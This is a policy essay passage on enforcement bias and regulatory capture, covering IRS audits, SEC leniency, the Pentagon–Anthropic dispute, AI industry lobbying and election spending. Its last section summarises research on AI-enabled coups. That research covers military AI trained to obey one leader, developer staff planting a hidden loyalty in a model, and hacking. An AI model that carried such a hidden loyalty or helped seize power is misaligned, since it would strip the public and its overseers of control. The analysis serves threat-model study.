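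The IRS didn't use race to choose whom to audit, but it audited Black taxpayers at a higher rate than other taxpayers. An important part of this gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited. The amount of unpaid tax didn't explain this, because the gap remained when Elzayn and colleagues compared claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

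This is largely because the IRS's main programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed credits, while people can also underpay by hiding income. Suppose one claimant wrongly lists a nephew as her child and receives $3,000 too much. Another, a self-employed builder, hides enough income to avoid $12,000 in tax and also collects $1,000 in credits he shouldn't get. If the IRS selects audits by looking for overclaimed credits, it will choose the first claimant, although the builder has cost the treasury more than four times as much.

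Elzayn and colleagues found that the claimants who underreported most were disproportionately non-Black people with business income, while Black claimants' returns more often seemed to break the rules about which children count. When they simulated an audit program that targeted all unpaid tax, it chose Black claimants less often than others. But the actual audit gap was larger than differences in overclaiming would imply, so the choice of target doesn't fully explain it. The IRS's data on matters such as child custody may also predict errors better for some groups than for others.

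Cost helps explain whom the IRS audits. It conducts about 70% of audits by post, which is cheap and works well for narrow questions such as whether a child qualifies. Finding hidden business income usually takes a trained examiner. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the number of examiners for postal audits fell by 15%, while the number with specialist expertise fell by more. It also reports that IRS software has historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreported anything, rather than how much. Such software would rank a taxpayer with a 70% chance of a $500 error above one with a 30% chance of a $50,000 error, even though auditing the first would uncover $350 on average and auditing the second $15,000.

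This is enforcement bias, but there is no sign that anyone intended it. The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023, after an early version of the study appeared, and said it would change how it selects these returns. The case is therefore a weak example of an alignment pathology, which requires that those who gain from a gap help to maintain it.

### Politically connected firms

Companies often spend money to influence the officials who police them. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that firms with long-term political connections through campaign contributions and lobbying were less likely to face SEC enforcement, and paid lower penalties when they did. Contributions to politicians well placed to put pressure on the SEC made the most difference. If connected firms fared better only because they were more honest, it shouldn't matter which politicians they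 gave money to.

Such pressure may still have a respectable motive. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (2015) points out that politicians also influence the SEC on behalf of voters, who might fear, for example, that a heavy penalty would lead to job losses.

Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017), in *Is the SEC captured?*, studied a milder form of oversight than penalties, in which SEC staff review a company's filings and write to it with questions. Politically connected firms were reviewed more often, on more issues and by more senior staff. Heese and colleagues see this as evidence against capture. But connected firms could still face fewer penalties if the SEC tends to write to them and penalise others.

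*Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied. If regulators would otherwise act against 20 of every 1,000 banks, they would act against about 11 of every 1,000 that lobby. Banks that lobby may differ from the rest in other ways, so Lambert also used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a bank more likely to lobby but should not otherwise affect how regulators treat it, and the result held. Lobbying banks were also riskier and performed worse, so better conduct probably does not explain the leniency.

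Lobbying can also give regulators accurate information. *Lobbying, Regulatory Enforcement and Corporate Governance* (Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel, 2019) found that bank groups with good governance but poorly performing subsidiaries were more likely to lobby. A regulator who learns that a troubled bank has competent owners may be right to hold back from enforcement. A Cato Institute brief on Lambert's study accepts that such motives are hard to rule out, but considers capture the better explanation.

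A company may get leniency without asking for it. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argue that political spending shows regulators how hard a company would fight. If one case against a combative firm takes an agency as much work as ten against quiet ones, the agency has a reason to leave the combative firm alone. In their model, large spenders obey the rules less than small spenders, yet the agency monitors them less. Gordon and Hafer tested this on 63 privately operated US nuclear plants and found that regulators did less inspection at plants whose owners spent more on politics. Safer plants also need less inspection, so the result depends on how well Gordon and Hafer measured safety.

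### When breaking the law pays

Suppose a company has revenue of €10 billion and the maximum fine is 3% of revenue, or €300 million. Breaking the rule would earn the company €50 million. If it has a 10% chance of paying the maximum, its expected fine is €30 million, so breaking the rule pays. If the chance is 50%, the expected fine is €150 million and obeying is cheaper. The expected fine equals the gain when the chance is 50 ÷ 300, or about 17%.

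Regulators often impose fines below the legal maximum. If a company would gain €50 million by breaking the law and the likely fine is €100 million, the chance of paying it must exceed 50% to deter the company. A high legal maximum does little to deter companies if cases are rare or fines are small.

Fines set as a percentage of revenue can still favour large firms, because a good legal defence costs much the same for a firm of any size. Suppose a large company faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If spending €10 million on lawyers cuts its chance of paying the maximum from 30% to 10%, its expected fine falls by €60 million. A firm with revenue of €10 million faces a maximum fine of €300,000, so it would never make sense for it to spend €10 million on lawyers. Agencies with small budgets also have a reason to choose opponents who can't afford a long fight. Together these pressures can produce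 5 fines for large firms and 20 for small ones even if nobody is corrupt.

Real managers also worry about prison, their reputations and doing the right thing, which is why many companies obey rules they could profit from breaking. But where enforcement is weak, those companies bear costs that less scrupulous competitors avoid.

### Disputes involving AI companies

Courts can't compare rates in a single dispute, so they ask whether officials followed the proper procedure, treated similar companies alike and acted as if they believed their stated reasons.

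The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how the US military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Defense Department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier having a veto over the military. Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not kept up with AI surveillance.

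On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* notes that this label has traditionally applied to foreign adversaries. The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

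| Question | District court in California, August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No; it could not reach the model once the military had it | Yes; it trained the model and could build in restrictions |
| Did the government retaliate against its speech? | Yes | No; it acted because contract talks had failed |
| Should Anthropic have had a chance to respond first? | Yes | No; national security made the matter urgent |

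Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) relied partly on the government's behaviour. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. After the ban, the department kept negotiating with the company. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

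The appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition of a risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military thought it had paid for. The dissenting judge replied that openly enforcing agreed restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

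The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, but they also disagreed about why the government acted. Anthropic refused the terms and criticised the government over the same few months, so the two possible motives are hard to separate. The best comparison would be a company that refused the same terms without criticising the government, but Hegseth said no other supplier had raised these concerns. The breadth of the ban is probably the strongest sign of retaliation. A failed contract can explain why the military stopped using Claude, but not why a company that makes army boots should be barred from using it for payroll.

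The California ruling blocks one designation, but the other still keeps Claude out of defence work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the appeals court's ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says such requests usually fail but that this one has a better chance than most. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

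An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The investigation is not a finding that any of them broke the law. Investigating a whole industry is harder to call selective than acting against one company, and it could show how competitors behaved in similar situations. The FTC could still be selective in choosing whom to sue.

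**xAI's turbines** in Memphis raise the opposite concern, that officials were too lenient. The company began running gas turbines at its data centre there in 2024 without air-pollution permits. Lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said aerial photographs showed as many as 35, and argued that federal law required permits from the start. xAI and the county health department said temporary turbines were exempt for their first 364 days. In July 2025 the county granted a permit for 15 turbines. In a January 2026 rule, federal regulators rejected the claim that such turbines are exempt as portable engines, which supports the NAACP's reading of the law. To tell whether the county favoured xAI, we would also need to know whether it had let less prominent companies run turbines on the same terms.

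Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. US officials already accuse the EU of targeting American technology companies, including when the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under a separate law in December 2025. The Commission says it applies the same rules to everyone. Most leading models on sale in Europe are American, so even a fair regulator might bring most of its cases against American companies. A better test than the share of American cases will be whether the Commission treats Mistral, a French developer, the same way for the same conduct, but the new powers are too recent to provide a useful record.

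### When software chooses whom to investigate

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and reclaimed them from parents who turned out not to qualify. From 2013 it used software that learned from past cases to give each application a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International found that these officials did not know why an application had received a high score.

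A small mistake could then ruin a family. Parents who had received €10,000 but could not prove they had paid €500 of their own share might have to return the whole €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, many of them falling deep into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in unlawful and discriminatory ways.

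Software was only part of the cause. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents for using the same childcare agency. The all-or-nothing approach would have been harsh however the cases were chosen. Still, automated selection changes enforcement in several ways.

A flaw in a shared program affects more people than one prejudiced official can, because the program processes everyone's files. If it wrongly flags 2% of a million applications, 20,000 families face an investigation. The program can also reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose 10% of applicants in each of two districts break a rule, and officials check 80 people in one district and 20 in the other. They find 8 violations in the first and 2 in the second. A program that learns from those totals will keep sending four-fifths of the checks to the first district, even though both districts have the same rate of violations.

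Software is also more consistent than people, which can make bias easier to find. An auditor with access to the Dutch program could have changed only an applicant's nationality and checked whether the score changed. Nobody can run that test on an official's memory of a case. But outsiders rarely get such access, and consistency doesn't guarantee fairness. The IRS could treat identical tax returns the same way and still produce a large racial gap, because it was looking for the wrong thing.

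A decision is harder to appeal when nobody can explain it. Appealing also burdens the citizen far more than sending an automatic letter burdens the agency. In a US audit conducted by mail, a taxpayer who doesn't reply in time generally loses the credit she claimed, and Elzayn and colleagues note that low-income households may struggle to understand the notice or find the documents. If the agency records a missing reply as a violation and uses that record to train its next program, the program will learn to flag people who have trouble answering letters.

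Automated selection could also make some favours harder to obtain, since a senator can't ask a program to spare a friend. But people still choose what the program looks for. An industry that persuades an agency to focus on other violations protects all its members without anyone intervening in a particular case. Regular random audits would help reveal this, provided the agency publishes the results and its inspectors know how to find the violations.

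## Has the AI industry captured AI policy?

An industry can protect itself by influencing which laws legislators pass, before regulators have any rules to enforce. AI companies have that chance in the United States, where Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety. Critics with opposite complaints say the companies have already captured policy. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, these critics would have to show that the companies' own efforts moved policy away from the public interest.

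### What policy experts saw

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, asking how the industry was influencing US policy. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the US and Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models.

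| Channel | Interviews that named it as important | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the US a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding university labs that can't afford enough computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
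| Status | 7 | Officials agreeing with a famous chief executive because they want to be near him |
| Influence over the media | 7 | Shaping how journalists cover AI |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who oppose regulation |

Most of the experts did not think the AI industry had captured US policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors.

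These counts reflect informed opinions and depend partly on the method. The interviewer showed the experts a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before the industry set up its large election funds, so the low count for donations is out of date.

The experts disagreed about what regulation is for, naming 14 goals between them. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven. People who want different things from a rule will also disagree about whether companies have made it worse.

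### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as the revolving door), market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances.

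The total depends heavily on the choice of articles. Twenty-five came from researchers' existing collection of articles about capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports on AI regulation from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%. The combined figures therefore don't measure how common each mechanism is.

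The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles, they had none in common. They discussed their differences and dropped labels they could not agree on, but another pair of readers might have settled on different labels.

Some of the mechanisms are very broad. "Government adopting industry framing" covers officials who repeat the industry's position and play down others, so an official who sides with the industry after weighing the arguments could get the same label as one who has merely absorbed its views. Another mechanism is disregarding existing laws. A company that breaches copyright may be doing serious harm, but it is breaking a rule rather than shaping one. With categories this broad, Birhane and colleagues found at least one mechanism in 64 of the 75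 Reuters articles.

They acknowledge that their results do not show whether any mechanism changed a policy, but they still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. The study is useful as a catalogue of tactics, and some of its cases are troubling. In four of the ten revolving-door cases, a public official still owned part of a company while in office. But a count of reported attempts can't show how much of AI policy the industry controls.

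### The lobbying bill

US companies must report what they spend on federal lobbying, so this channel is easier to measure. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September, 61% more than a year earlier. The three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

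The quarterly total is uncertain. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), the companies' own filings show $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. These add up to $5.79 million, which is less than POGO's total. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. Those methods make the companies' spending hard to compare, but they don't clearly explain the gap.

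Meta spent more than any of the three. It spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

These sums are small for the companies. If Anthropic really pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity, its lobbying for the quarter cost about as much as 75 minutes of that capacity. A company with so much at stake could afford to lobby even if it thought it would probably fail.

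The totals also don't show what the companies asked for. Infobae reports that Anthropic lobbied on export controls and on making data-centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households. OpenAI discussed security tests for its most advanced models and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* that in some of this lobbying, the companies seek public support rather than freedom from rules.

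Other industries lobby against AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Overall, more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI that year, overwhelmingly for corporate interests, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen (reported in Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*).

### Forty-one winners out of 48

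Election spending was much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, and "dark money" groups don't disclose their donors. The centre, which campaigns for limits on political spending, describes the donors as a single industry buying influence, but its total combines money from people who want opposite policies.

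| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Investor Marc Andreessen; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

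NDTV Profit published these results in the week of the election. Leading the Future's record looks far better, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. Even if the group's money makes no difference, on average 42 of the 48 will win.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. It makes a group look powerful and may earn the gratitude of people who were going to win anyway. She found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of 12 competitive races with a declared winner. Her count can't be used to judge how well the AI groups did on their own, because it combines the two industries, and the most expensive defeat, in Ohio, was the crypto industry's.

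The AI industry's biggest bet in the general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina (Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future's network spent more than $4.1 million on her campaign, and she lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. But Democrats did well across the country and won control of Congress, so her defeat may be weak evidence about the effect of the money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow (2026)) describes the part that anger about data centres played in the Democrats' success.

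Both groups put most of their effort into primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. According to an analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and about $8.5 million in the run-up to the general election. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. Some of the 41 winners may therefore owe their seats to Leading the Future, but testing this would require their primary results.

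**Alex Bores** fought the most expensive of these primaries. He had written New York's law on advanced AI models and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost in June 2026, even though the group supporting him spent nearly twice as much. Attack advertising may work better than praise, or voters may have preferred another candidate, but one race isn't enough to tell which.

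His defeat could still influence other legislators. A state senator thinking about sponsoring an AI bill now knows it may bring $8 million in opposition spending. But the race also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Arab48 reports a poll in which about three-quarters of likely voters said AI super PAC support would make them less inclined to vote for a candidate.

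Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

The group may not need many allies to block a law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators can stop one. This makes it easier for a company to prevent new rules than to get strict ones passed, even for the same spending.

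### Blocking rules or writing them

Critics mainly accuse Leading the Future's backers of wanting to block regulation. Much of this dispute is about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Pre-emption was a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

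In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds from states that kept them. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban, but a president can't repeal state laws by executive order.

Supporters of pre-emption reasonably argue that a developer selling the same model in every state could face 50 sets of reporting rules, which a small company would find harder to manage than Google would. Opponents answer that Congress might cancel the state rules and put almost nothing in their place. Both arguments can be right, so the strength of the federal replacement matters more than pre-emption itself. A federal law with tests and penalties as strong as California's would save companies money without weakening protection, while one that only cancelled state rules would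 give companies what they wanted and leave the public less protected.

Brockman's donations fit this accusation because he helps run a company that the rules would cover, though he may sincerely believe that regulation would slow useful research. His motive matters less than whether the money led legislators to change a policy, and nobody has shown that it did.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening the public to capture regulation, and said the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested to the Senate in 2023 that AI models be licensed, which could keep newcomers out in the way Stigler described.

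Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in staff and paperwork. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $50 million.

Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported an exemption for smaller companies. California's 2025 law on advanced AI places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which largely addresses the complaint about start-ups. It does less for a challenger with revenue of $600 million, which would spend 1.7% of its revenue on a rule that cost $10 million to comply with.

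An economist interviewed by Wei and colleagues doubted that regulation would add much to the existing barriers to entry, because a company that can't afford a billion-dollar training run is already excluded. Another expert said developers were not trying to keep out competitors because they had yet to make AI a commercial success. That reason no longer holds, because OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at close to $1 trillion, according to the Campaign Legal Center, and now have a great deal to protect.

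A former congressional staffer gave Wei and colleagues a more plausible version of Sacks's charge. A large company may ask the government to require what it already does. If Anthropic already runs a safety test, for example, a law that makes every developer run it will cost Anthropic nothing extra, while its competitors will have to catch up. But the public may also want every developer to run the test. The law would be a case of capture only if it did little for safety, or if a cheaper rule would have protected people equally well.

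The people who make these accusations often have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture, including Andreessen's investment firm, which funds start-ups that would have to obey the rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but Public First's $63 million is a counterexample.

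Sacks and Steinhauser could each be partly right about different companies. The evidence for blocking is currently stronger because it includes an attempt to cancel state laws. The evidence for entrenchment is mostly a motive, and the main law Anthropic supported exempts the smallest companies from most of its duties.

### A promise to the White House

On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House. Infobae reports that they promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

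Suppose an auditor finds a fault in a new model that would take a month to fix, and the delay would cost the company $500 million in sales. A law could let a regulator forbid the release, but the accord leaves the decision to the company, whose shareholders would bear the cost of waiting, while most of the harm from a bad release may fall on others. The accord could still do some good, because a published audit would embarrass a company that ignored it, and the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a business that breaks its public promises.

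Whether the accord is a sign of capture depends on what would have happened without it. If Congress was about to require audits and dropped the idea because the companies had promised them, the accord weakened regulation, which Carpenter and Moss would call corrosive capture. If no law was likely, the public gained a few promises and lost nothing. Congress showed little sign of being close to passing such a law in September, but the accord may make the next bill easier to resist.

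Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that companies making earlier voluntary commitments were setting the agenda for regulation by publishing their own standards first. Legislators who start from a company's standard may copy its gaps too. Copying can also be sensible, because the company has at least shown that the standard is workable.

### Who informs the regulators?

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues studied who gives US agencies evidence through public comments. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 government proposals and requests about AI, and used language models to help identify the sources each comment cited.

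Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments, or 27% of the total. That is far below the 81% that industry sent in Wagner's study of air pollution rules. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Tran and colleagues counted trade associations separately and left out comments shorter than two pages. Still, the AI agencies heard from a wide range of people.

Businesses also cited less evidence than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies did. A company can therefore send a short, informal comment and leave the legal argument to its association.

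Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. That seems right if capture means overwhelming officials with technical reports. But citations measure only published information. An AI company that describes how its own unreleased model behaves has nothing to cite, and outsiders can't supply that information. A low citation count may therefore mean that a company had little evidence, or that it had evidence nobody else could check.

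Universities' comments may also be less independent than they look. Academics often need the AI industry's money and computing power, and its influence over them came up in ten of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues. Tran and colleagues recorded when a commenter cited its own organisation's work, but this would not show who had paid for a professor's research. Of the 779 commenters, 38 made more than half of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

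Nobody yet knows what effect the comments had, because many of the proposals have not led to rules. A separate study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues cite, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Private meetings may matter more. One of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues said industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023. Meeting registers can show who attended, but they usually don't show what persuaded the official.

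### From attempt to proof

Public lobbying reports and donations show that AI companies try to influence policy. It is much harder to show that they have changed the outcome. The Senate overwhelmingly rejected their allies' attempt to override state AI laws, and the executive order that followed gave the companies only part of what they wanted.

New York is a better case. The bill Bores wrote allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After technology companies and investors lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul approved a version in December 2025 that reduced the maximum to $1 million. But Hochul said she wanted to bring the law closer to California's, which is a legitimate reason. Proving capture would require evidence that lobbying changed her mind and that the lower fine leaves the public less safe. The effect on safety is not obvious, because even $10 million is a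 small sum to the largest developers.

Industry lobbying over the European Union's AI Act had similarly mixed results. An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold for the strictest duties. Cédric O, a former French digital minister with a stake in the developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. The final Act still covers general-purpose models, although most open-source ones have lighter duties. Birhane and colleagues report that a later code of practice, drafted with industry participation, grew weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights became optional. This may be weak capture, but the weakening alone does not prove it, because governments and experts also argued about the wording.

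The evidence does not support the claim that the AI industry as a whole has captured AI policy. Companies disagree about which rules they want, and the US government has barred one of the leading developers from defence work. It is more likely that some companies have weakened particular rules. The hardest cases to judge are bills that never reach a vote. If a committee chair drops a bill after a private meeting, there is no weaker version to compare with the original, and the chair may have had a good reason to drop it.

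## Could AI make concentrated power permanent?

A company can't block a bill by itself, so its lobbyist has to win over a committee chair. Rulers and owners also depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to collect taxes and workers to run the machines, and all of these people can refuse.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag legislators out of the chamber. The 190 legislators who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the quick ending to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who acted half-heartedly. If Yoon had instead sent machines built to obey him, they might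 have cleared the chamber.

### Why rulers need supporters

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) explains rulers' behaviour by the number of people whose support they need to stay in office. Those people form the winning coalition. They come from the selectorate, which is everyone with some chance of joining the coalition. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In a modern democracy, it is all the voters.

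Suppose a ruler has revenue of 1,000, and each supporter he needs wants benefits worth 5. If he needs 100 supporters, they cost him 500, which leaves 500 to spend as he likes. If he needs only 10, they cost him 50, which leaves 950.

The number of supporters also affects what a ruler provides. Suppose clean water for the whole country costs 300 and is worth 5 to each person. A ruler with 100 supporters will provide the water, because private favours worth as much to them would cost 500. If he has only 10 supporters, the favours cost 50, so he will choose those instead. The two options cost the same at 60 supporters.

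A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate is also very loyal. If a rival needs 10 supporters and can pick them from 10,000 people, a person who helps the rival win power may get nothing afterwards. This is one reason autocrats like rigged elections with universal suffrage, which remind supporters how easily the ruler could replace them.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. Large coalitions and democracy usually go together, so a test has to separate their effects. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that Bueno de Mesquita's team had used a method that attributes any effect the two share to coalition size alone. In the test on government spending, the coefficient on coalition size was 2.32 with that method, but −4.47 when Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy and income directly, meaning that larger coalitions went with less spending.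 Most of the theory's other important findings disappeared too. In a 2008 reply, Bueno de Mesquita's team accepted the criticism of their method but reported that new tests supported the theory for 28 of 31 public and private goods. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that democracies treat their citizens better because their rulers need more supporters.

If the theory is right, AI that can replace soldiers and officials shrinks the winning coalition. A ruler who needs 2 supporters instead of 10 pays 10 instead of 50, and has even less reason to provide clean water. But he still needs technicians to maintain and update the AI, and they could become as hard to replace as the maintenance workers in Crozier's tobacco factories, unless AI learns to do their work too.

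### Seizing power with loyal machines

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three ways AI could leave a tiny group making all the important decisions about the future. The group could use AI to seize control of existing institutions. It could become so rich that institutions no longer constrain it. Or people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and to organise against it, which the profile calls epistemic interference. The profile treats this third way mostly as something that would help the other two happen.

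Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed seizures of power in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*. A coup of this kind needs several things to happen:

1. AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers, police or officials.
2. A government deploys them so widely that they could overpower the people who still do those jobs.
3. One person or a small group gains control of them.
4. Nobody else notices in time, or those who notice can't stop it.

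A head of state could gain control openly, if the government trains its military AI to obey them rather than the law. Staff at the developer could also give the model a hidden loyalty before the army buys it, or someone could hack it. Davidson and colleagues add that a few people might have months of exclusive access to an AI model far better than anyone else's, and use it to plan a coup or design weapons.

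A small force can be enough to seize power. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

AI could remove the protection that comes from many people deciding separately. Suppose a plot needs 20 unit commanders, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If copies of a single AI model command all 20 units, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance of any refusal may be only 10%. The same uniformity could also protect the public, because a model that reliably rejected illegal orders would reject them in all 20 units, whereas on average 18 of the 20 human commanders would obey.

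No army could yet hold a capital city without human soldiers, so the first two conditions are unmet. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and a group that took over one government would still face every other government. But governments can set the chain of command for military AI long before it can replace soldiers. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about whether a developer may decide which military tasks its model refuses.

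### Getting rich enough to ignore everyone else

A strike works because it costs the employer money. A bus company that loses $100,000 each day its drivers stay at home will pay a lot to get them back. If software drives nine of its ten buses, the same strike costs it $10,000 a day.

On the economic route, this happens to most workers at once. Wages fall, and income moves to the people who own the AI. Governments then collect most of their taxes from a few companies, so they gain much less than before from having healthy, educated citizens, who used to produce more and pay more tax.

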